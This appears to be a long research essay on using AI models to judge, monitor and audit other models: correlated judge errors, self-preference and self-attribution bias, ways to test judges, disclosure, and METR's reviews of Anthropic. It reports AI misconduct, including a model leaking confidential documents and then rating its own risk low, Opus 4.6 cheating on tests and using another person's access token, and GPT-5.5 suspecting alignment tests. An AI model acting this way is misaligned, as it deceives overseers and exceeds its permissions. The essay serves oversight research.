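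Using a different company's model only partly avoids shared errors. On the 14,042 questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Models that were one standard deviation more accurate agreed with others over 5 points more often. On a second leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by almost 7 points, and sharing a basic design raised it by a further 8.

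*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that model judges favor models that make mistakes similar to their own. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The large Qwen2.5 judge marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

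Models that are more similar to the judge also tend to be more accurate, so Goel and colleagues also compared scores after adjusting for accuracy. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. This doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, because that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it better or worse, which nobody yet knows how to do.

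Both studies found that better models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. Goel and colleagues saw this across 130 models. They think this similarity makes relying on AI for oversight riskier, because people find it harder to spot capable models' mistakes and so have more reason to leave that job to other models.

### Going easy on its own actions

The way an assessor asks for a judgement can also change it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge the same actions in two contexts. In one, the action appeared in a new conversation as something to assess. In the other, it appeared as something the model had just done, and the user asked about it afterwards.

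In one experiment, researchers hid instructions in a program's comments that led models to write insecure code, then asked the models whether to approve the code. In one setting, the models were five times as likely to approve it when it appeared as their own earlier work.

Another experiment tested whether GPT-5 could tell working code from broken code. When it scored code in a new conversation, it gave the working code a higher score in about 99% of pairs. When it wrote and scored code in the same reply, that figure fell to 89%. Its scores rose much more for broken code than for working code, so a stricter pass mark would not fully correct the problem.

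In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes forwarded confidential documents to outsiders. In some cases, it rated the risk at 0 out of 10 immediately after acting, but at 9 or 10 when asked in a new conversation. Similar shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

A developer could easily miss the problem in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's code, it ranked about 99% of pairs correctly, even when the conversation presented the code as Sonnet's own. The bias in coding appeared mainly when a model judged work it had actually produced. A company that tests its monitor on a stored set of other models' mistakes would expect it to rank 99% of pairs correctly, but it might rank only 89% correctly in use.

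Explicitly telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect, typically changing the average score by less than half a point out of 10. Chae and colleagues seem to have found the opposite when they labelled selections of story elements, sometimes falsely, as the judge's own or another model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 on a 7-point scale, whichever model had made the selection. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's.

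The two results are closer than they look, because 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, while half a point out of 10 is 5%. Labels probably have a modest effect, which is easier to detect in thousands of story scores than in a comparison of insecure programs. The effect was smaller still when Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

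The experiments by Khullar and colleagues were short and fairly simple, and a model may behave differently after working on a task for ten hours. Anthropic's security incident suggests that the problem can also occur in long tasks, since fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 recognised a real computer system much more readily than the copy that had been attacking it did.

### The value of a second opinion

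An assessor who distrusts one judge can add another, but the benefit depends on whether they miss the same violations. Suppose that each judge misses a share *p* of violations. Give a judge a 1 for every violation it misses and a 0 for every one it catches. Its average is then *p* and its variance is p(1 − p). The correlation *r* between the two judges' misses is their covariance divided by that variance, and the covariance is the share both miss minus p²:

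r = (share both miss − p²) ÷ p(1 − p)

Rearranging this gives:

share both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two judges each miss 10% of violations, the share both miss is 1% plus 9% times *r*, the correlation between their misses. Both miss 1% of violations if they are independent (*r* = 0) and 5.5% if *r* is 0.5.

Two studies give some idea of realistic correlations, though for easier subjects than law. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 differently configured judges and found an average of 0.34 for judges from different families and 0.53 within a family. With the 10% miss rate, those figures would give:

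| Two judges | Correlation | Violations both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Average pair (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Identical | 1 | 10.0% |

Choosing a judge from another family would reduce joint misses from 5.8% to 4.1%, a useful improvement but still far above the 1% expected from independent judges. These correlations include false alarms as well as misses, so the figures for violations alone could be higher or lower. The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found can't be used in the formula because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

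In the earlier example of a regulator with 1,000 files, a second checker whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's would catch only four or five of the ten missed violations, instead of nine. If false alarms had the same correlation, it would also raise only about 40 new ones instead of 81, so the regulator might think it was unusually precise.

Adding more judges soon stops helping. If every pair in a panel of *n* judges has the same correlation, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

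n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* are equivalent to about 2.6. Adding more judges can't raise this number above 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation between judges. For a panel with the within-family correlation of 0.53, the limit is 1.9. If a company reports that ten of its own models cleared a new one, those ten verdicts may amount to about two independent opinions.

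Adding more models from the same family doesn't help with violations that none of them can recognise. Suppose that 5% of violations are of this kind, and that each model misses about 5% of the rest at random. Each model then misses about 10% overall, and the correlation between two models' misses is 0.47. Two models both miss 5.3% of violations, and three all miss 5.0%. A hundred models would still miss the 5% that none of them can recognise.

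Kohli's panel behaved much like this. On 51 of 1,000 questions, all nine models were wrong. Independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%, while independent judges would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

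These questions may exaggerate the problem. Kohli counted the answer most of 100 people gave as correct and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so nine models that shared a defensible minority view would all be marked wrong. But he found that difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the shortfall. Pombal and colleagues found more encouraging results for panels. On the instruction tests, a majority vote of five models from different families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained.

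### From quizzes to legal and safety judgements

No model in these experiments judged its own compliance with a law. The yes-or-no tests by Pombal and colleagues come closest in form to a compliance check, and the insecure code and leaked documents that Khullar and colleagues used come closest to a safety assessment. An assessor should give more weight to those results than to models' preferences between news summaries.

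AIReg-Bench can't show whether AI judges favour legal writing by models from their own family, because an OpenAI model wrote all of its documentation. Two of the four OpenAI judges were more lenient than the legal experts and two were slightly stricter. Without excerpts by another company's model, we can't tell whether these differences reflect a preference for the family's writing or how strict each judge is in general.

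Bias may affect a model's judgements about legal language more than its marking of a quiz. Li and colleagues found the strongest bias on subjective questions, and the medical results point the same way. A model should have little trouble deciding whether a company keeps its logs for six months, but deciding whether human oversight is adequate or a risk is acceptable takes more judgement, and a familiar style of argument could influence the answer. Bias can also appear in mathematics and code. Roytburg and colleagues found some of the clearest remaining self-preference on MMLU, whose answers are either right or wrong, and GPT-5's ratio of 20 came from code.

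The risks also depend on who wrote the text. If engineers write a compliance file without AI, the checker has no work of its own to favour, but two checkers can still miss the same violation. If the checker or a related model wrote the file, all these problems can occur together. When Claude Mythos 5 reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it assessed the company's account of Claude models, so experiments on how models judge their own essays apply only loosely.

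None of these studies measured the correlation on rare and severe failures, which matters most for safety assessments. It could be lower than on quizzes if dangerous behaviour is so obvious that any competent judge would flag it, or higher if the behaviour looks acceptable to every model with similar training. The latter is the worry about the related judges in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.8.

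Many of the models in these studies are also one or two generations old. Newer models should miss fewer violations, but their remaining mistakes may be more alike. Suppose two old judges each miss 10% of violations, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, while two new ones each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. Then 3.7% of violations get past both old judges, and 3.1% get past both new ones. But when the first new judge misses a violation, the second misses it too 62% of the time, compared with 37% for the old pair. The assessor would let fewer violations through with the new pair but learn less from the second judge's agreement.

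## Choosing, testing and disclosing the assessing model

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its new model claims to have finished programming work that it hasn't finished. The developer has 20,000 transcripts of the model. People would need more than 3,300 hours to read them at ten minutes each, so models will do most of the reading. The developer has to choose those models, measure their mistakes, protect the test from tampering and tell readers what it did. A regulator with many compliance files to review would go through the same steps.

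### Choosing who reads

The developer has six kinds of reader to choose from:

| Candidate | Capability | Independence | Confidentiality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assessed model | Often the best available | None | Transcripts stay inside | Low |
| A current sibling | Close to the best | Weak | Transcripts stay inside | Low |
| An older, weaker model from the same developer | May miss newer kinds of fault | Weak, but it is less able to deceive on purpose | Transcripts stay inside | Lowest |
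| Another developer's hosted model | Can match the best | Better, unless its maker gains from a harsh verdict | The supplier receives the transcripts | Market price |
| Another company's open-weight model | Usually somewhat weaker | Better, and nobody can change it midway | Transcripts stay inside | Hardware and staff |
| People | Good on hard cases, slow on long ones | Depends on who pays them | Depends on their contracts | Highest |

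The confidentiality column changes for a regulator, because if the regulator used a hosted model from the company under review, that company would receive the regulator's questions.

A sensible rule is to start with the most independent model that is allowed to see the documents, and move to one more closely related to the assessed model only if the first fails the tests below. Confidentiality does not always require a related model. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, the researchers sent no patient data to hosted models. They also ran an unrelated open-weight judge on their own computers to see whether it could reach comparable decisions more cheaply.

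Human assessors can also have conflicts of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) endorses a rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares. That would exclude many of a developer's own staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that excluding everyone with any past connection would go too far, and favours disclosing conflicts and managing them in proportion.

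The team can also give different jobs to different models. A model closely related to the one being assessed is useful for flagging additional problems, since people can check its flags. Relying on it alone to decide what passes is risky because people will seldom reread what it has passed.

This suggests passing a transcript only if every judge passes it, and having a person read the rest. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a study of models that check database code, uses the same rule. If two judges from different families each miss 10% of violations, and their misses overlap as much as in the labelling study described earlier, the pair misses about 4%. But people have to clear more false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 1.5% of good transcripts, with the same overlap, the pair wrongly flags about 2.5%. In our example, that is nearly 500 transcripts instead of 300.

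A third judge from a new model family would probably help more than one from a family already on the panel. *CoEval* (2026), which ranks models using a panel of judges, found that the mix of families mattered more than the number of judges.

So the developer might have its older model and another company's open-weight model read everything, with people reading whatever either one flags.

### Planting known violations

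A model judge that did well on one task may do badly on another. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a list of 45 questions for anyone using a model judge, warns that users often assume earlier studies have validated a judge for their purpose. It recommends piloting the judge on a random sample of cases plus some difficult ones.

To measure how often a judge misses violations, the team needs cases that it knows contain one. It could take transcripts in which the new model finished the job, delete one of the files the model wrote, and leave the closing message unchanged. The message's claim that the job is finished is now false, but it is still in the new model's own words, so the test also captures any leniency towards that style. The judge should see these cases in exactly the same form as the real ones, since how an action is presented can change the verdict.

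If a judge misses a share *p* of violations, and the cases are independent, its chance of catching all *n* planted ones is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 planted violations and a miss rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A judge that misses 1% or more would therefore get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. If the judge does get a perfect score, the team can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation for a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of cases. The limit rises quickly if the test is smaller or the judge misses something:

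| Planted violations | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

These limits hold only if the planted violations resemble real ones. Suppose 90% of real false claims are like the planted ones, and the judge misses 1% of those. The other 10% are of a kind nobody on the team thought of, and the judge misses half of them. Its true miss rate is then 5.9%, even though it may have caught every planted violation.

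Variety matters for the same reason. Three hundred transcripts that all involve a deleted file may test the judge on only one kind of violation. The team could collect false claims that earlier models actually made, and ask people who didn't write the judge's instructions to invent others. If a model helps to invent them, it should come from a different family than the judge, because a model from the same family may not generate the violations that the judge can't recognise.

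The team also needs transcripts that it knows are compliant, since a judge that flags everything would catch all 300 violations. It should improve the judge's instructions on one set of cases and measure the miss rate on another. Otherwise, it may learn only that the instructions work on those 300.

### Having people grade a sample blind

Planted cases can't reveal a kind of violation that nobody planted, but a random sample of real transcripts might. The people who read the sample should not know the judge's decisions, because they may defer to them.

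In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In their invented example of good practice, three experts with doctorates in microbiology independently grade a random 192 of 1,920 answers, and their grades correlate with the model judge's at about 0.8 on average.

A high correlation with the experts' scores doesn't show whether the judge is lenient. If it gave every answer two points more than the experts did, the correlation would be perfect. The team should also report the average difference and count the mistakes in each direction.

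Judges can miss many false claims even when people check a random sample of the transcripts they passed and find none. Suppose the two judges in our example flag 900 of the 20,000 transcripts, and people confirm that 410 of those contain a false claim. People then read a random 300 of the 19,100 transcripts the judges passed and find no false claims. The team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the passed transcripts contain a false claim. But 1% of 19,100 is about 190, so the judges could still have missed nearly a third of all the transcripts that contain one.

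The planted test gives a much lower figure. If both judges missed the same three of 300 planted violations, the upper limit on their joint miss rate is 2.6%, which would mean about 11 missed claims alongside the 410. The two results are compatible. The planted test is more precise, but it assumes that the planted violations resemble the real ones. The random sample avoids that assumption but can rule out only a large number of misses. A team that reports just one of these results should at least say which test it used.

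To keep the readers blind, the team can mix the 300 passed transcripts with the 900 flagged ones. Reading these 1,200 would take one person about 200 hours, which is 6% of the time needed to read every transcript.

Human checks can change a result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR estimated the length of task that GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by how long a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. People then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Checking only the failures would have missed the problem, because the automatic scoring had counted these attempts as successes.

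A mixed panel of models cannot replace people. When the two people in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues agreed on a verdict, the panel of four model families gave the same verdict 57.1% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched theirs 42.1% of the time. The models were older and the comparisons were often close, but a team that relied on the panel alone would not have known how poorly it matched human verdicts.

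### Changing the judge and hiding the author

The team should also have a different judge read some of the same transcripts. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the makeup of the panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with an evenly mixed panel. If the developer's older model flags 20 transcripts out of 1,000 and an unrelated model flags 40, people should read the transcripts on which the two models disagree. The difference alone doesn't show whether the first judge is too lenient or the second too harsh.

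Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this on a large scale with recent models. Eight models, two from each of four families, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked about patient care. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. The researchers compared the place that a model gave its own answer with the average place that the other seven gave it:

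bias = average place from the other judges − place from the answer's own author

If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is two places. The average bias was 1.22 places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places for a small Qwen model and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These judges read full answers, so writing style may explain why they showed a bias that Chae and colleagues hardly found with lists of story elements. But a model may also rank its own answer higher because it agrees with the medical advice in it. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so we don't yet know how often the model that wrote an answer was right about it and the other judges were wrong.

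A test of whether a model favors its own answers can give opposite results depending on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower out of 5 than the other judges did, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher. A team that compared only the scores would conclude that Terra judged its own answers harshly.

Hiding the author's name does little about this bias. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the written marking criteria didn't help either, as the bias was 1.26 places on 100 questions. Hiding names is still worth doing, because it takes almost no effort and false labels shifted scores in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, but it shouldn't count as proof that the judge is impartial.

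Adding judges from other model families does more to reduce bias toward a model's own family. Ansari and colleagues found that judges from an answer's own family ranked it 1.27 places higher than other judges did. On a panel with two judges from each of four families, the two from the answer's family would raise its average rank by a quarter of that, or about 0.3 places, and not at all if they didn't vote on it. The researchers recommend mixed panels, though they didn't test whether such panels agree better with doctors.

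Our developer has only one model to assess, so hiding its name achieves even less. A better test is to plant the same kinds of false claim in transcripts from an unrelated model, remove both models' names, and compare the miss rates. If the older model from the same developer misses 12 of 300 false claims in the assessed model's transcripts and 4 of 300 in the unrelated model's, the team has a reason not to use it for the final verdict.

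### Protecting the test

A team that can change a test after seeing the results may keep fixing it until the results look right, and may believe that each fix was justified. So before the first real run, the team should save the tasks, the scoring code, the judge's version and instructions, and the result that would count as a failure. It can then give someone outside the team a digital fingerprint of those files, which is a short code that changes if a single character does. The outsider can later use it to confirm that the files haven't changed, without having read them.

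McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state whether they set their thresholds before or after running a test. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a project to make reports of AI tests easier to compare, covers code checks before the run and a dated record of any departure from the plan. If the scoring program turns out to be wrong after the code is frozen, the team should still fix it, write down why, rerun the test for every model in the comparison, and publish both results.

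The assessed model may propose repairs to the code, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but a person who can explain each change in their own words should approve it. Reading the change may not be enough, so the team can also keep a few dozen recorded runs whose correct scores it already knows and rescore them after every repair. If a repair makes the program count unfinished runs as "no sabotage", a recorded run that should fail will pass. If nobody has time to understand a change, the team should drop the affected test and report that it is missing.

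The logs need protection from the assessed model as well. A separate program, using an account the model can't access, should copy every action to storage that accepts new entries but not edits. Telling the model to leave the logs alone is not enough, since Opus 4.6 once found and used another person's access token when it couldn't log in. The logs should include failed and repeated runs, because a team could otherwise run a test five times and keep only the best result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends a record that links each finding to the tested configuration, the evidence and the decisions made in the analysis.

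Finally, the team should name one person who may overrule the judges and the human readers, and who isn't responsible for the release date. This person should give reasons of the same length whichever way they decide. HUD's deregulation tool lacked this balance, because staff had to write more to keep a rule than to delete it. The team should also publish the number of decisions in each direction, so that readers can see if, for example, 30 verdicts were overruled and all 30 changes made the model look safer.

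### What to tell readers

Three reporting schemes cover much of this, but each leaves something out. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, concentrate on the people who carry out an evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* covers a test from its design to its later reuse, and STREAM covers the details of chemical and biological tests:

| What readers would learn | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards | STREAM |
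|---|---|---|---|
| Which model graded, and how | No specific question | Model, instructions and settings | Model, modifications, process and an example of the instructions |
| Whether anyone checked the model judge | Only whether anyone reviewed the evaluation | Tests of reliability or bias against independent checks | Comparison with people or another model judge, and how far they agreed |
| How the judge is related to the assessed model | No | Only through a general question about independence safeguards | No |
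| Conflicts among the people involved | Financial interests, past payments, contracts and how the auditors were selected | Who built and ran the test, and how human judges were paid | Qualifications and affiliations of human graders |

In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues warn that model judges may favour models from their own family. They require developers to disclose the affiliations of human graders, but don't require them to say how a model judge is related to the assessed model. Readers can often guess the relationship from the models' names, but not whether one model learned from the other's output, which can also bias a judge. A developer can also get full credit without checking its judge if it briefly explains why it didn't.

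Developers have often disclosed much less than these schemes would require. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found that only three gave details of the evaluators' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. Even those details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human score for comparison. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the STREAM standard. All three missed the same seven criteria. For example, none stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. McCaslin and colleagues hadn't yet published STREAM when the reports came out.

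More recent figures are no better. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a model's result on the same test. They checked these reports for the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. The outside evaluators had reported 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers had reported none.

For the test of false claims, a short statement could cover most of what readers need:

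> We tested how often Model N claims to have finished programming work that it has not finished. Two models read all 20,000 transcripts. Model O is an older model of ours, and we trained Model N on some of its output. Model P is an open-weight model from a company with no financial interest in ours, but we do not know whether it was trained on our models' output. Before the real test, we planted 300 false claims in other transcripts by Model N. Model O missed 12, Model P missed 15, and both missed 3. For claims like these, the pair's miss rate could be as high as 2.6%. In the real test, at least one model flagged 900 transcripts. Two of our engineers, who both own shares in our company, read these mixed with 300 that both models had passed, without knowing which were which. They found false claims in 413 of the flagged transcripts and none of the others. Our head of testing overruled them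 seven times, five times in Model N's favour, which reduced the total to 410. That is 2.1% of all transcripts, but our sample cannot rule out 3%. Model N also proposed 14 repairs to the test code, of which an engineer outside the release team approved 11 and rejected three. We froze the code before the real test and have not changed it since.

Some details may be too sensitive to publish, such as examples from a test about biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer show these to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

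### Is disclosure worth the trouble?

A developer could publish that statement and still have a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are badly flawed. Under the accountants' code, disclosure alone wouldn't cure an unacceptable threat to independence either. A developer might also use disclosure as an excuse, but telling readers that a sibling model did the grading doesn't make that model independent.

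Disclosure makes a bad test easier to recognise. Readers who know that Model O is a relative can give more weight to Model P, and those who see "3%" know not to rely on "2.1%". Disclosure may also improve the test, because a team can't report a judge's miss rate without measuring it. The statement could be false, and Staufer and colleagues concede that disclosures are hard to verify. They note that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. An outside reviewer with the protected logs could at least check the numbers.

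The other objection is that honest developers are penalised for disclosing. Staufer and colleagues worry about the extra work, especially for small organisations. Writing the statement shouldn't take long, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. The 200 hours of reading are a bigger burden, but testing the judge properly requires them whether or not the developer publishes the result. A small company could plant 60 violations instead of 300 and report that its judge might miss up to 5%.

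The damage to reputation is harder to avoid. A developer that reports 410 false claims and five favourable overrulings will look worse than a competitor that publishes a single reassuring sentence. While disclosure is voluntary, the competitor has little reason to say more. A common reporting form would help, because readers could see which lines the competitor had left blank. Reuel and colleagues already display missing information this way for thousands of models, without grading them. Regulators and large customers could also disregard an all-clear from a judge whose error rate nobody has measured.

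## Third-party auditing of developers' assessments

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. When the evaluation group METR asked for details, it learned that five of the 16 had at first answered that a replacement was likely within three months or already possible. Anthropic then asked those five what they meant. Four changed their answers, and the fifth never gave a direct one. The most sceptical option on the form was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have counted as a no.

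METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) identified problems with a survey by Anthropic. Anthropic's own staff could have found the same problems, but they had written the survey and were relying on it.

### What an outsider adds

An outside reviewer's requests for information sometimes lead a developer to find faults. Anthropic's staff found the fourth break-in because they were collecting material for METR. In another exchange, Anthropic told METR that its own test of how well Opus 4.6 completes suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments, a concern that a developer checking its own report might not have considered.

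Outside evaluators can also read evidence that the public can't. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to restrict it. The model kept answering correctly, but Apollo could also read its reasoning. In 52% of those samples, Apollo found clear signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, which makes the correct answers less reassuring. It found no such signs in the comparison samples. OpenAI describes the case in its guidance for outside evaluators and says that METR and Apollo have had this kind of access since GPT-5.

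How much an outside review is worth depends on a few conditions:

- The reviewers can see the evidence itself, and not only the developer's summary of it.
- They don't need the developer's money.
- They can publish bad news.
- They know the subject well enough to notice what is missing.
- They have tools that don't share the developer's blind spots.

METR is largely independent of AI companies financially. It lives on donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office, accepts no funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it does take large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using their models. A reviewer with too few tokens could make a model look weaker than it is. In one UK government test of hacking skills, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and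 performance was still rising at the end. METR could now probably buy many of its own tokens, since its *Updates* record about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

Anthropic's survey was about AI research, which the company treated as an early proxy for automated research in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. Auditors who specialize in AI can notice a gap in this kind of argument but may not have the knowledge to fill it.

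### Four reviews of one company

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments four times in 2026. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), came out in March and covered the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of Anthropic or its customers. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found significant weaknesses in the analysis behind three of Anthropic's four main claims.

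METR was most doubtful about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests. Many of those tests used invented scenarios, which METR expected the model could recognise as artificial. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR did not use identical methods for the two models, but the cheating suggested there might be other bad behaviour that nobody had found.

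METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible evidence, but it isn't available to a reviewer who has to decide before a release. It also looks weaker in hindsight, because Anthropic had not yet discovered Opus 4.6's January break-in.

In May, METR (2026) still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it didn't think Anthropic had shown this. METR relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion given only Anthropic's original evidence.

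METR also criticised Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. A model that wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction would fall short of full automation, but it could still speed up AI development enormously. METR objected to the wording of the survey as well. One heading asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", from which employees could infer the answer their employer had in mind.

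In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, the same section that Claude Mythos 5 had reviewed. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

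METR published two documents about automated research in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. The accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

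| Review | What METR could read | Anthropic's control over the text | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | The unredacted report, plus answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto or redact; METR reworded one minor point | Risk very low, but several supporting claims weak |
| May | A private supplement with the survey questions, plus material from March | Could veto or redact; did neither | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish it |
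| October | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither | Risk probably low, but Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher one |
| November | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact any non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence | Risk low, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

### What a veto does

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing any of the first three reviews but never did, although two were embarrassing. A veto can still distort what the public reads. If a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the three worst, readers see seven good ones and may think it has a clean record.

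METR had some protection against this in March and May, because Anthropic let it say throughout that a review was under way. If no review had appeared, people would have asked why. METR also published two versions of each review, one of the report it first received and one that accounted for Anthropic's revisions. After the revisions in March, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Readers can compare the versions and judge whether Anthropic had fixed the problems or talked METR out of its objections.

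Neither protection helps if reviewers soften a sentence in the first draft because they know the company can block the whole document. Nobody outside would see that happen, and the reviewers might not notice it themselves. METR wanted to end general vetoes in future reviews. It had already avoided them in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which none of the companies had to approve the text. Even so, METR said it had not designed the pilot to hold the companies robustly to account.

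### Six desks at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Its members get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

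Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories that it fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) includes Anthropic's statement of these terms.

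The October review of the misalignment section came out five days after the announcement but under the old terms, because Anthropic had engaged its reviewers earlier. The November review better shows how useful high access is. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and one was unwelcome enough to make the news. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, although its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down.

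METR had much less freedom to publish the evidence. For the November documents, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories listed in the announcement. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help every competitor, and a safety group should not want to publish it.

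The redactions still matter because much of the missing evidence was ambiguous. METR said that the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Readers could reasonably accept a simple count, such as zero break-ins, without seeing the logs, but they would want to examine evidence this ambiguous for themselves. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers what is missing.

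*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) appeared six weeks before the redacted assessment. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers have to trust them not to lie but don't have to trust their judgement. Publishing evidence also lets other scientists assess the evaluators. If reviewers published only a verdict, a company could hire a friendly group and nobody could tell. By her standard, the March review did better than the November assessment, even though METR had far less access in March.

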